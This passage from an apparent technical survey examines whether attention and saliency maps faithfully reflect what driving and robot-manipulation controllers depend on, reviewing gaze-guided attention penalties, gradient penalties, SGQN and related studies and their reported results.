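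This intervention on the words shows that the driving depends on them to some extent. The test was favourable because the supplied sentences were true and the right response was to stop. A false sentence, such as "the light is red" at a green light, would better show how much the model relies on the words relative to the image, which the controller also receives directly.

In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) ran tests of that kind on four newer models, using other datasets. These models write out their reasoning before they produce a trajectory. Manalu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with text that called for a different manoeuvre, and subtracted the change that a paraphrase caused. The effect was largest in Alpamayo-1.5, whose trajectory moved by 0.64 metres on average, about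 a fifth of the change from blanking its cameras. In AutoVLA, deleting the reasoning had a larger effect than changing its meaning. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) likewise found that false premises in the reasoning did not change the trajectories proportionately.

Editing the sentences would reveal nothing about the 2018 system, because its controller acts before the explainer writes. But another of Manalu and colleagues' tests would suit it well. They took the object that a model had given as its reason, erased it and its shadows and reflections from the camera images, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer cited the object, but the new trajectory did not always match the manoeuvre that the reasoning described. In the 2018 system, one could erase a red light and check whether the predicted braking disappears along with the sentence about the light. If only the sentence changed,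 the explainer would have been responding to the image and not to the controller's reasons.

A simpler check needs no image editing. For cases in which a model generated a statement that it would move left or right, Manalu and colleagues checked which side its trajectory ended on. AutoVLA's trajectory matched its statement in 187 of 202 cases on one dataset, but Alpamayo-1.5's matched in only 71 of 155. Some of the mismatches may not be real contradictions, since a car can edge left on a road that bends right. Kim and colleagues could have run the same check in 2018 by comparing descriptions such as "the car turns left" with the controller's predicted change of course. Instead, they compared the descriptions with the onlookers' texts and had judges rate them for correctness.

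## Controllers trained to attend where people look or where labelled objects are

The penalty in Kim and colleagues' 2018 system pulled a text explainer's attention towards that of a frozen controller, so the penalty's coefficient could not affect the driving. Other researchers apply the penalty to the controller's own attention, using a target map from outside the network, such as where a person looked or where a labelled object is. The controller then learns what to do and where to attend at the same time, so the coefficient λ can change how well it acts.

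*Neurosymbolic Imitation Learning with Human Guidance* (2026) lists other uses of gaze in training. Some methods crop or mask the image around the predicted point of gaze, and others train the network to predict gaze alongside the action. A penalty is easy to add to an existing controller because it needs gaze data only during training. All five studies below use imitation learning, in which the controller learns to reproduce an expert's recorded actions.

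### Predicted gaze for a robot policy

Pani and Yang (2026), in *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, penalised the attention of π0, the predecessor of π0.5. They summarise the instruction as a single vector and compute how strongly it attends to each image patch in the last layer of the vision-language model. This gives a map S for each camera, and training minimises

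L = L_action + λ KL(G ‖ S)

where L_action is the error in the predicted motion and G is a map of human gaze over the same patches. As with the text explainer's penalty, neglecting a patch in the target costs more than attending to some extra patches.

Robot datasets rarely include eye tracking, so Pani and Yang predicted gaze with GLC, a network trained on first-person video. Because they averaged its heat maps over frames before and after the current one, the target can reveal what the robot is about to do. If the arm reaches for the left-hand bowl a moment later, the gaze map may already highlight that bowl, and the penalty then directs the policy's attention to the object that matters.

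They tested the policy on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four groups of tasks. The table gives success rates in per cent after 30,000 training steps.

| Task group | λ = 0 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 | 95.5 | 88.4 | 44.2 |
| Object | 91.7 | 97.3 | 90.8 | 50.6 |
| Goal | 84.3 | 92.6 | 85.1 | 41.7 |
| LIBERO-10 | 66.1 | 77.9 | 64.4 | 30.1 |
| Average | 82.0 | 90.8 | 82.2 | 41.6 |

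The smallest coefficient, 0.001, raised average success by 8.8 points over the unpenalised policy. At 0.01 the gain had disappeared, and at 10 success was about half the baseline. These results support Pani and Yang's conclusion that gaze works best as gentle guidance. But they tested only three values, so the best coefficient could be below 0.001 or between 0.001 and 0.01, and the sharp drop in success could begin anywhere between 0.01 and 10. The success rates at 0.001 are also the paper's main results, so choosing the best of three coefficients on the same tasks may have inflated the gain slightly.

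About half of the gain on the spatial tasks comes from one task, picking up a bowl next to a plate, where success rose from 50 to 100 per cent. As a control, Pani and Yang trained another policy with a uniform target, which pulls attention towards an even spread. Average success on the spatial tasks fell to 57.1 per cent, but on the bowl task it rose to 70.7. The baseline's low score on that task may therefore have been due to chance.

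The uniform target used as a control did a lot of harm, which shows that the penalty affects the robot's behaviour and that not every penalty on attention helps. Replacing GLC with DeepGaze, which predicts gaze from single frames, gave 86.3 per cent, hardly better than no penalty. This fits the idea that the policy benefits from information in the target about the coming motion, though the two predictors also differ in other ways.

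Pani and Yang measured the change in the map by the share of predicted gaze that fell on the ten most attended patches. This share rose from 19 per cent without the penalty to 51 per cent with it. They report it for only one penalised policy, so the sweep shows how control changed with λ but not how the map did. The overlap also measures agreement with the training target, which any effective penalty will increase. The rise is evidence that the map became more plausible, but they did not mask the attended patches to test whether it became more faithful.

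In another experiment, Pani and Yang blanked one camera during testing. Success on the spatial tasks fell by 31 points with the penalty and 30 without it, so the penalty barely changed how much the policy relied on that camera. They also trained a policy on images that were sharp near the predicted gaze and blurred elsewhere. It succeeded 78.5 per cent of the time, 7 points below the baseline. They suggest that the blur removed useful context, such as the shape of the table. If so, a policy whose attention map highlights only the bowl may still be using the table.

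On a physical robot, the penalty raised success from 32 to 44 per cent, from 64 to 72 and from 30 to 40 on three tasks. (The paper's discussion of limitations nevertheless describes tests on a physical robot as future work.)

### Gaze recorded from robot operators

*GazeAct* (Pani, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses recorded gaze instead of predicted gaze. Twenty people operated a two-armed robot by watching its camera images on a screen, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze 300 times a second. The dataset has 12,000 demonstrations of 40 tasks. The penalty has the same form as before, and the main policy is π0.5.

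An operator sees one camera image at a time, but the policy receives three. Pani and colleagues therefore use depth measurements and matched visual features to calculate where each gaze point would appear in the other images. In a check of five tasks, this worked for 71 per cent of the targets in the right wrist camera and 79 per cent in the left. When it fails, they place the target at the centre of the image, so a sizeable minority of the wrist-camera targets do not reflect where the operator looked.

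Over 18 real tasks with 100 trials each, the penalty raised average success from 48.1 to 58.6 per cent, and it helped on every task. In a sweep on six of the tasks, with the same coefficients as the earlier study, success was 59.5 per cent without the penalty, 73.5 at λ = 0.001, 58.0 at 0.01 and 38.0 at 10. The agreement between the studies is encouraging, but two researchers worked on both, so it is not independent confirmation. Neither sweep tested a coefficient between 0.01 and 10.

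On the same six tasks, uniform targets reduced success to 49.5 per cent and targets at the image centre reduced it to 55.5 per cent. Predicted gaze raised it to 67.2 per cent, a little over half the gain from recorded gaze. The content of the target clearly matters. Central targets do harm when the policy gets nothing else, so better transfer between cameras might increase the benefit of recorded gaze.

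Pani and colleagues compare the attention maps only by eye. In their examples, the penalised policy attends to a rice cooker's button and a syringe, while the baseline's attention is more diffuse. They report no measure of how the maps changed with λ and no test with the button or syringe masked.

### A minimum share of attention

A gaze penalty keeps pulling until the two maps match. *A³-VLA* (2026) asks for less. If m is the share of the instruction's attention that falls on the target object, the penalty is

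max(0, 0.25 − m)²

The penalty is zero once the target object has a quarter of the attention, and the policy can distribute the rest freely. A second penalty of the same form encourages the token that holds the robot's joint positions to attend to the robot. Both penalties have a coefficient of 0.1. Another training term brings the features of the target object closer to those of the instruction.

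The method needs no gaze data or manual labels. It selects patches that stay still before the gripper makes contact and change afterwards, since these probably show the object the robot moved. A segmentation network then follows the object through the other frames. Like the averaged gaze, the target shows the policy in advance which object the demonstration is about.

On VLABench, a simulated benchmark in which robots must pick out objects such as a particular playing card, average success rose from 47 to 64 per cent for π0, from 41 to 67 for π0.5 and from 16 to 40 for OpenVLA-OFT. Without the penalty on the instruction's attention, π0 reached only 52 per cent, so that penalty accounts for most of π0's gain.

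The paper also varied the shared coefficient while holding the other settings fixed. A small coefficient was enough for a significant improvement, and success fell as the coefficient increased, probably because the action then had too little influence on training. The gaze studies found the same pattern. Raising the required share of attention too far also weakened the benefit slightly, and the paper suggests that the policy was then ignoring the rest of the scene. If so, the rest of the scene helps the policy act.

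*A³-VLA* offers example maps as evidence that attention now falls on the objects named in the instructions. It includes no masking test and does not measure the maps at different coefficients.

### Object masks for a driving network

In *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a driving network to attend to labelled objects in the CARLA simulator. The network, CIL++, receives images from three cameras, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and outputs steering and acceleration. CARLA records what every pixel shows and how far away it is. Porres and colleagues used these records to mark vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders within 20 metres, or 40 metres in towns with multi-lane roads.

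Their penalty is the KL divergence from this mask to the average attention that each image region receives in the network's last attention layer. They tried seven coefficients from 0.1 to 10 on eight hours of driving. Higher values gave better results, with success up to 47 points above the unpenalised network's. They adopted 10, the highest value they tried, so the optimum may be higher. They do not report the success rate or any measure of the map for each coefficient.

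For the main test, the controllers trained on 14 hours of driving in one town and then drove in another town with new weather. The table shows the percentage of routes completed, with the standard deviation over three runs.

| Network | Routes completed |
|---|---|
| CIL++ without masks | 41.3 ± 8.1 |
| Mask added as an extra input | 42.0 ± 7.2 |
| Image multiplied by the mask | 66.0 ± 9.2 |
| Attention penalty, accurate masks | 79.3 ± 13.0 |
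| Attention penalty, noisy masks | 71.3 ± 6.1 |

The noisy masks imitate the errors a segmentation network would make on real roads, with blobs of varying intensity and damage to the masks of larger objects such as cars. Most of the gain remained with these masks, which matters because real footage does not come with perfect labels.

With 55 hours of training data from several towns, the penalty raised completion only from 70.0 to 73.3 per cent, which is within the noise. The infraction score still improved from 0.51 to 0.70, where 1 means no infractions. The smaller gain in completion suggests that the masks partly supply knowledge the network could otherwise have learned from more driving data.

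The network whose input image was multiplied by the mask could not depend on anything outside the marked objects. It completed fewer routes than the penalised network, which received the whole image. Perhaps the penalised network was using something outside the masks. But the masks used for the multiplication were predicted by another network, and errors in them could also explain the difference.

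In one of the paper's examples, a pedestrian approaches and both the original and the penalised network correctly brake, but only the penalised network's attention map is readable. Porres and colleagues present this as a gain in interpretability, but it also suggests that a network can react to a pedestrian that its map doesn't show. They don't report deleting the pedestrian in the simulator and running both networks again, which would show whether each one was braking for the pedestrian.

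### Causal confusion

A controller trained to imitate an expert learns whatever predicts the expert's action, including cues that only accompany it. Suppose a car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is on in every training image that shows braking, so a controller can fit the data by braking whenever the light is on. When that controller drives, the light stays off until the car brakes, so the car never starts to brake. Researchers call this *causal confusion*.

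Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, use gaze to counter it, because an expert who brakes for a red light usually looks at the traffic light and not at the dashboard. Their penalty acts on how active the network is at each location, not on attention weights. They average the absolute values of the last convolutional layer's outputs, apply a softmax and enlarge the result to the size of the image. The target map has a blurred spot at the current point of gaze and fainter spots for earlier and later ones. With M pixels, the loss is

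L = L_action + λ (1/M) Σ_i (map_i − gaze_i)²

They tested the method on 15 Atari games, training eight networks per game. In a second version of each game, they planted a misleading cue by displaying the previous action on the screen. An imitator can score well on the training data by repeating that action, because players often do the same thing for several frames. Compared with plain imitation, the penalty raised scores by 13 per cent on average in the normal games and by 27 per cent in those with the planted cue.

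Of the five studies, this one comes closest to testing dependence, because the misleading cue is known and its effect on the score can be calculated. According to the scores in the paper, the cue lowered scores from their normal level by an average of 30 per cent for plain imitators and 22 per cent for penalised agents. The penalty therefore seems to have reduced the agents' reliance on the cue, but most of the loss remained. Banayeeanzade and colleagues do not report a more direct test, which would change the displayed action, leave the game as it is, and count how often the agent changes its move.

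The gain in the normal games is weaker evidence about where the agents looked, because OREO, a method that hides random objects during training and uses no gaze, had the same 13 per cent gain there. With the planted cue, OREO's gain was only 11 per cent.

In CARLA, the driving score was 8.2 per cent higher with the penalty on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent higher on new ones. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained only one network per method, so chance could account for much of this. The penalty's coefficient was only 0.0001 in CARLA, compared with 10 for Atari. Both maps lie between 0 and 1, so the penalty can add at most 0.0001 to the CARLA loss. Unless the action loss was also tiny, the penalty seems unlikely to have changed much. They chose both coefficients by a search but do not report how performance or the maps varied with the coefficient.

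Banayeeanzade and colleagues also offer a proof that such a controller ignores misleading cues if the cues do not affect the expert's gaze and the gaze map alone is enough to reconstruct all of the network's image features. The action would then depend only on gaze, and so could not depend on the cues.

They acknowledge that neither condition holds in practice. A gaze map can show that the driver looked at a traffic light, but not whether it was red. A useful controller must keep more information than the gaze map contains, and that information may include a misleading cue. Such cues can also distract experts. The researchers discarded recordings in which the player or driver was distracted, but a brief glance at the dashboard light would still make the light part of the target. The method also does not address temporal cues, such as a tendency to repeat earlier actions in smoothly changing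 situations.

As evidence that the penalty makes the controller easier to interpret, the paper shows two moments from a left turn in CARLA. The penalised controller's attention map covers a cyclist and oncoming cars, while the other controller's map is hard to read. The paper compares the maps only by eye and does not check whether removing the cyclist would change the driving.

### How a map can move while the decision stays the same

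The braking controller described at the start shows how a penalty can improve an attention map without changing what the decision depends on. The controller attended mostly to the pedestrian but braked mainly because of the van. Suppose the people who supplied the target also looked mostly at the pedestrian, so the penalty pushes the attention weights toward 0.9 for the pedestrian and 0.05 each for the van and the gap.

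| Region | Old weight × readout | New weight × readout | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.7 × 0.1 | 0.9 × 0.078 | 0.07 |
| Van | 0.2 × 2.0 | 0.05 × 8.0 | 0.40 |
| Gap | 0.1 × −1.0 | 0.05 × −2.0 | −0.10 |

Training can bring the penalty to zero by adjusting the readouts, without changing any contribution. The car still brakes because of the van, and the heat map is even more misleading than before.

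Real networks can do something similar in several ways. In the three robot studies, the main penalty acts on how the instruction tokens attend to the image, but the action tokens, which produce the motion, attend to the image with their own weights. When Shi and colleagues blocked this direct route in π0.5, the policy almost always failed, so it needs information that the route carries. The penalties can influence the route indirectly because they also shape the image features that the action tokens use, but they do not force the action tokens to attend to the same places as the instruction tokens.

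CIL++ averages the vectors of all the regions after the last attention layer. If that layer has the usual skip connections, the average also includes each region's vector from before the layer, even if no other region attends to that region. With Banayeeanzade and colleagues' penalty, the network can keep its activity at the dashboard light low and multiply that activity by a large weight in the next layer.

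The penalties may still have changed what the controllers use. Changing the readouts to compensate requires additional learning, and attending to the right object may be an easier way to reduce both parts of the loss. But we can't determine which of these happened just from a map that matches its target.

### What better results in changed scenes can show

Better generalisation is indirect evidence that a penalty has changed which parts of the image a controller relies on. If a robot finds a bowl partly by the colour of the wall, it should fail more often in a room with different walls, and a penalty that makes it rely on the bowl instead should improve its performance there. But a robot that has become better at grasping bowls will also do better there, even if it relies on the wall as much as before.

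The table shows how much each policy's success rate fell in the robot studies when the scene changed. The first two rows are from Pani and Yang's spatial tasks, the third is from the 18 real tasks of Pani and colleagues, and the last is from *A³-VLA* with π0.5. Success rates are in per cent, with the change in percentage points in brackets.

| Change | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
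| Different lighting | 85.9 to 77.2 (−8.7) | 95.5 to 89.1 (−6.4) |
| Camera noise | 85.9 to 82.1 (−3.8) | 95.5 to 91.3 (−4.2) |
| Moved or altered objects, new distractors | 55.8 to 40.3 (−15.5) | 66.8 to 50.3 (−16.5) |
| Unseen textures | 41.6 to 17.6 (−24.0) | 66.8 to 42.4 (−24.4) |

Except when the lighting changed, the penalised policies lost about as many points as the others, and most of their advantage was already present in the familiar scenes. They did keep a larger share of their original success in three of the four cases. With unseen textures, for example, the penalised policy kept 63 per cent and the baseline 42 per cent. Whether points or proportions are the fairer measure depends on why the attempts failed, which the papers do not break down.

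So the results could reflect a shift in dependence, but the penalties may instead have helped mainly by indicating which object each demonstration was about. A policy that learns this faster should do better everywhere, and the studies report faster learning. Pani and Yang's penalised policy was already 7.6 points ahead on the spatial tasks after 20,000 steps, and Porres and colleagues' penalty helped most when data was scarce.

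A direct test would compare a policy trained with the penalty to one trained without it, masking the target object and then the background in the same images. If the penalty has shifted the policy's dependence from the background to the object, the penalised policy's actions should change more than the other's when the object is masked and less when the background is masked. To test whether its map is also more faithful, one would check whether masking the highly ranked patches changes the action more than masking the others. Zhang and colleagues' random-masking score could provide this measurement for π0.5, since an evaluation does not have to run in real time. None of the five studies reports such a test.

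### Why the coefficients cannot be compared

Setting the coefficient λ to 10 halved the success of Pani and Yang's robot policy, but Porres and colleagues chose the same value for driving because it worked well. The results do not conflict, because λ can only be interpreted relative to the two losses it balances.

Before weighting, the penalties differ greatly in size. If the gaze target lies on a single patch out of 256 and the policy spreads its attention evenly, the KL divergence is ln 256, or about 5.5, and with λ = 0.001 it adds 0.0055 to the loss. The penalty in *A³-VLA* can never exceed 0.25², or 0.0625, so with its coefficient of 0.1 it adds at most 0.00625. The coefficients differ by a factor of 100, but the weighted penalties in these cases are almost the same size. Training also depends on the slopes of the penalties, which differ too.

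The action losses also differ. The robot policies based on π0 learn to turn random noise into a motion, and their loss measures the error in that process. Porres and colleagues use the absolute error in steering and acceleration, each on a scale from −1 to 1. Even within one study, Banayeeanzade and colleagues needed coefficients for Atari and CARLA that differ by a factor of 100,000.

The targets also differ. Porres and colleagues' masks cover nearly everything a driver has to react to, so a network that matches them closely can still attend to all of it. A gaze map may cover only one small spot, and matching it exactly could keep a robot from seeing the place where it has to put the object down. This may partly explain why the driving network tolerated such a strong penalty, though the two networks differ in too many ways to be sure.

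Comparing penalties by their effects would be more useful. For each coefficient, researchers could report how far the map still is from its target, how well the controller performs, and how much its actions change when the attended regions are removed. Of these five studies, only Pani and Yang measure a map, reporting an increase in overlap from 19 to 51 per cent for a single penalised policy. With all three measurements at a range of coefficients, researchers could tell whether control deteriorates because the controller attends too closely to the target or because a large penalty leaves the action loss with too little influence on training.

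## Controllers trained through their own saliency maps

In the last version of the braking example, the controller satisfied a penalty on its attention weights by enlarging the readouts of the regions to which it gave little weight. A penalty on the output's sensitivity to the image prevents this. With the attention held fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to a region's contents includes both the attention weight and whatever the later layers multiply it by, so shrinking one factor and enlarging the other to compensate does not reduce the penalty.

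### Penalising the gradient

The idea comes from classifiers. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, mark the parts of each input that should be irrelevant and penalise the gradient there. Training minimises

L = L_class + λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)² + λ₂ Σ_i θ_i²

L_class is the usual classification loss, and the last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. In the middle term, x_nd is feature d of example n (for an image, one pixel), and ŷ_nk is the predicted probability of class k. A_nd is 1 if the feature should be irrelevant and 0 otherwise. Ross and colleagues shrink the gradients for irrelevant features instead of enlarging those for relevant ones because nobody knows in advance how large a relevant gradient should be.

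In one test, each image of a handwritten digit had a grey square in one corner. The square's shade encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, a small network scored 99.6 per cent in training and 55 per cent in testing. With the penalty applied to the square, test accuracy rose to about 96 per cent, which is what the same network achieves on ordinary digits. Because randomising the shade is an intervention on the square, this is direct evidence that the penalty reduced the network's dependence on it.

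Another test combined four measurements of iris flowers with 30 measurements of tumours, so that either group could predict the class. Removing the flower measurements lowered accuracy from 92 to 81 per cent. After training with the penalty on those four features, removing them barely changed accuracy.

For most experiments, Ross and colleagues set λ₁ to 1000. They could not choose it by accuracy on held-out data, because such data usually contain the same misleading cue. They recommend raising λ₁ until the classification loss and the gradient penalty are about equal in size. Changing λ₁ by a factor of ten made little difference, but a far larger value reduced the network's accuracy to chance.

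### A linear model and a saturated one

Suppose a controller brakes with strength y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the signal from the brake lights of the van ahead and x₂ is the signal from the dashboard light in the earlier example of causal confusion. If the two signals are always equal in training, any weights that sum to one fit the data equally well. Because the model is linear, the gradient with respect to the dashboard light, w₂, is exactly how much the braking changes when that signal changes by one unit. A penalty λw₂² with any positive λ therefore selects w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and the controller ignores the dashboard light.

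The coefficient matters more when the misleading cue is the better predictor. Suppose the dashboard signal matches the driver's braking exactly, while the brake-light signal includes noise with a quarter of the variance of the braking itself. The weights that minimise the expected squared error plus λw₂² are

w₁ = 4λ / (1 + 5λ) and w₂ = 1 / (1 + 5λ)

At λ = 0 the controller relies entirely on the dashboard. Its weight on the dashboard falls to 0.17 at λ = 1 and 0.02 at λ = 10. If the braking signal has a variance of one, the training error rises from 0 at λ = 0 to 0.14 at λ = 1 and 0.19 at λ = 10, so anyone who chose λ by accuracy on such data would choose zero.

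An input can also have a large effect even where its gradient is small. Suppose the braking is 0 while the dashboard signal is below 0.25, rises steadily to 1 as the signal reaches 0.75, and then stays flat. In the training images the light is either off (0) or on (1). The gradient is zero in both cases, so the penalty is zero, yet switching the light on raises the braking from 0 to 1. In the digits test, the square had ten possible shades, so a network could have depended on the square in this way only if its output were flat around each shade. That may be part of why the penalty worked so well.

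Ross and colleagues' formula avoids one kind of saturation. When a two-class classifier is 99 per cent confident, the gradient of its probability is only about 0.01 times the gradient of the score behind that probability. The formula instead uses the gradient of the summed log probabilities, for which the factor is 0.98. But this does not help if the flat part lies deeper in the network, as it does in the dashboard example. *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) argues more generally that a gradient penalty makes a model robust to changes in irrelevant features only if the model is smooth enough, and that enforcing this smoothness may reduce accuracy. It favours training the model to withstand actual changes to those features, but finds that this also has limits when there are many irrelevant features.

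Saliency maps are a poor guide to whether such training has worked. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared several methods that train image classifiers to ignore everything outside a region marked by experts. The methods improved accuracy on images that differed from the training data, but the improvement did not correspond strongly to how far the saliency maps had moved towards the experts' regions.

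### Making the salient pixels sufficient

Marking irrelevant pixels takes work. *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) uses the controller's own saliency map to mark them instead. The method, SGQN, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In SAC, a critic estimates the Q-value of an action, and an actor learns to choose actions with high estimates. Both use the same image encoder.

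For an image s and an action a, SGQN computes a saliency map of the critic's Q-value and keeps only the pixels with the highest values. The threshold ρ sets how many. At ρ = 0.95 the mask M keeps the top 5 per cent, and at 0.98 it keeps the top 2 per cent. The critic then minimises

L_critic = L_Q + λ E[(Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²]

L_Q is the critic's ordinary loss, and s ⊙ M is the image with every pixel outside the mask set to zero. The second term, the consistency loss, is small when the critic gives the full and masked images the same value.

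Another loss trains the encoder f to retain the information needed to predict the mask:

L_map = E[BCE(M̂(f(τ(s)), a), M)]

Here τ blends the image with a random photograph, and M̂ is a small network that predicts the mask from the encoder's features. The binary cross-entropy (BCE) grows as the predicted mask differs more from the real one. To keep this loss low, the encoder's features have to identify the same important pixels even with the photograph blended in.

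The consistency loss handles the saturated dashboard light better than a gradient penalty does. Because the light's gradient is zero, its pixels should fall outside the mask. Blacking them out while the light is on changes the output from 1 to 0, which the loss penalises. But the loss only uses black as a replacement, so a critic could still react to other content in the same place. The loss also makes the salient pixels sufficient for the value but does not require each of them to be necessary.

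SGQN's saliency map and consistency loss both apply to the critic, but the actor controls the robot. Huber and colleagues' Atari tests showed that something can affect an agent's estimate of its future reward without affecting its next action. The map is therefore at best an indirect explanation of the robot's actions.

### Results on changed backgrounds

Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk and balancing a pole on a cart. They then tested the agents with the background replaced by natural videos. In a harder version, they replaced the ground and the shadows as well. The table shows average scores out of 1,000 over the five tasks, with five training runs per task.

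| Training method | Original scene | New background | New background, ground and shadows |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| SAC with consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| SAC with map prediction | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| SGQN (both) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

SVEA, the best earlier method on the harder test, trains the critic on altered images. It scored 836 with new backgrounds and 468 on the harder test.

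In the last two rows of the table, adding the consistency loss to map prediction left the score in the original scene unchanged but doubled the score in the hardest one. Unlike with the attention penalties, greater skill at the task is unlikely to explain the gain, since the agents were no better in the original scene. The consistency loss therefore probably reduced the agents' dependence on the background.

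The effect of the loss coefficient λ on this is unknown, because Bertoin and colleagues report neither its value nor a comparison of different values. They did vary ρ on two tasks with small objects. Lowering it from 0.98 to 0.95 reduced the cart-and-pole score in the hardest scenes from 569 to 457, but barely changed the score for catching a ball in a cup (782 and 789). They had originally chosen ρ by a quick visual search, looking at the masks, so a human judgement of plausibility entered a method that is supposed to find the important pixels by itself.

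### Whether a wrong cue can reinforce itself

SGQN takes its mask from the critic it is training, whereas Ross and colleagues' mask comes from outside the network. In the linear controller, SGQN's consistency loss would reinforce whichever cue starts with the larger weight, even if it is the wrong one. Suppose both signals equal 1 whenever the driver brakes, and training starts with w₁ = 0.4 for the van's brake lights and w₂ = 0.6 for the dashboard. The dashboard has the larger gradient, so a mask that keeps one of the two signals keeps the dashboard. The output is 1.0 with both signals and 0.6 with the mask, so the consistency loss is 0.4², or w₁². Reducing that loss lowers w₁, and keeping the braking accurate then raises w₂, until w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1. If the starting weights were swapped, the controller would end up using only the van.

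Bertoin and colleagues say that their method relies "on the assumption that initial saliency maps are reasonably good", but they argue in an appendix that it is robust to bad ones. An untrained critic's map is close to random, so the first masks keep pixels scattered over the whole image. Neighbouring pixels contain much the same information, so the scattered ones are usually enough to estimate the value. The ordinary loss L_Q still pushes the critic towards correct values, and the maps improve as it learns.

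This explains well why a bad initial map does not prevent learning. It does not show that the critic will learn to use the right cue when two cues predict the reward equally well, because L_Q is then the same whichever cue it uses. Reinforcement learning offers some protection, since the agent tries its own actions. An agent that braked only when the dashboard light was on would soon learn that this works badly. But trying actions would not expose a cue that stays reliable throughout training, such as the walking figure's shadow.

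The drop from 906 to 747 when the ground and shadows changed too is consistent with some remaining dependence on them, though the changes may also have made the figure harder to see. A sharper test would be to add a small, perfectly reliable cue to the training scenes and remove it afterwards, much as Banayeeanzade and colleagues did with the displayed action in Atari games. Bertoin and colleagues report no such test. Their benchmark is a fairly easy case for a method that searches for a few informative pixels, because its fixed background predicts nothing about the reward.

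SGQN's use of guided backpropagation adds to the concern. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a classifier's weights, the maps from this method hardly changed. Their conclusion is disputed, as described earlier, but a method that tends to trace outlines whatever the network has learned would favour sharply outlined objects. On these tasks, that object is usually the robot. If this contributed to SGQN's success, SGQN would do worse where the misleading cue also has sharp edges.

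Bertoin and colleagues recognise that a map used as a training target is no longer a good measure of success, so they also show maps from two other methods, Guided GradCAM and occlusion. Guided GradCAM is a poor check because it includes guided backpropagation. Occlusion, a perturbation method, is a better one. In their examples, the occlusion maps of SGQN agents fall mainly on the cart or the finger, while those of other agents include more of the background. This comparison is only by eye and covers two tasks, but it does concern which regions the agents depend on. More recent work, such as *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), still builds masks from the critic's own gradients.

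### Scoring the maps against relevant regions

*Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SCPL, an extension of SGQN. SCPL applies the consistency loss to altered images as well as original ones, each with its own saliency mask, and trains the critic to give both images the same value. It also trains the encoder to predict what happens next and the actor to choose similar actions for both images. The coefficient on the consistency losses is 0.5, and Sun and colleagues do not test other values.

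They also measured how well the agents' saliency maps match the task-relevant regions in the hardest scenes, though they do not explain how they obtained those regions. The table shows the average score and two of their measures, F1 and AUC. AUC here is the chance that a relevant pixel ranks above an irrelevant one.

| Agent | AUC | F1 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEA | 0.833 | 0.462 | 467 |
| SGQN | 0.862 | 0.463 | 747 |
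| SCPL | 0.908 | 0.566 | 853 |

These metrics measure plausibility, since they compare a map with the regions that ought to matter. They also don't track performance closely. SGQN scores 280 points higher than SVEA, but their F1 values are practically the same. Sun and colleagues also report pixel accuracy (0.932 for SGQN), but if the relevant regions covered 5 per cent of the image, a map that highlighted nothing would have an accuracy of 0.95.

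Other measurements in the paper come closer to measuring dependence. Sun and colleagues find that the KL divergence between an agent's action distributions in the training and test scenes is smallest for SCPL. They also show each agent 20 poses in front of 40 backgrounds each, and SCPL's actions group by pose more clearly than the other agents' do. Holding the pose fixed and changing the background is an intervention, so these results indicate how much the action depends on the background. SCPL has an advantage because it trains the actor to keep this kind of divergence low, but the test videos differ from the photographs used in training.

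None of these measurements tests whether the saliency map ranks regions correctly, which would take a masking test.

It is also hard to isolate what the saliency masks contribute. Adding only the critic's part of SCPL to SAC raised the score in the hardest scenes from 145 to 733. But that part includes training on altered images, and SVEA, which does this without masks, reached 467. If the implementations are comparable, the remaining difference suggests that the masks help. Results on robot arms are less favourable to SGQN. Bertoin and colleagues found that SGQN did better than SVEA on average in two robot-arm tasks with changed colours and textures. But Sun and colleagues added a third task and used different scenes, and in their tests SGQN averaged 36.7 in the easier scenes and 42.0 in the harder ones, while SVEA averaged 48.5 and 46.7.

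In CARLA, Sun and colleagues trained agents at noon in clear weather and measured how far they drove without a collision. SGQN's average distance fell from 614 in training to 208 in new weather, and SCPL's fell from 643 to 352. At sunset on a wet road, SGQN's average was 39. Low sun changes how both the road and the lane lines look, so even a controller that relied only on the lane lines could fail. Failure in a changed scene therefore does not establish that the controller was using the wrong region.

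### Human saliency as an input

Human judgement can also guide a controller without a penalty term, which leaves no coefficient to balance against the control objective. In *ViSaRL*, Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024) asked an annotator to click on the parts of a few images that matter for a task, such as a drawer handle. They used these annotations to train a network to predict saliency maps for other images. They then trained an image encoder to reconstruct missing patches of both the images and the maps, froze it, and trained a policy on its features. The policy receives a predicted saliency map with every image.

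Average success across four simulated tasks was 48 per cent with images alone, 57 per cent when the encoder had seen the maps only during its own training, and 65 per cent when the policy also received them. On a real robot, success rose from 14 to 27 of 40 attempts with only ten annotated images per task.

With a simpler encoder, supplying the map as an extra channel raised success from 46 to 58 per cent, but multiplying the image by the map lowered it to 36 per cent. As with Porres and colleagues' masked driving images, the controller may have needed information from outside the regions people considered relevant.

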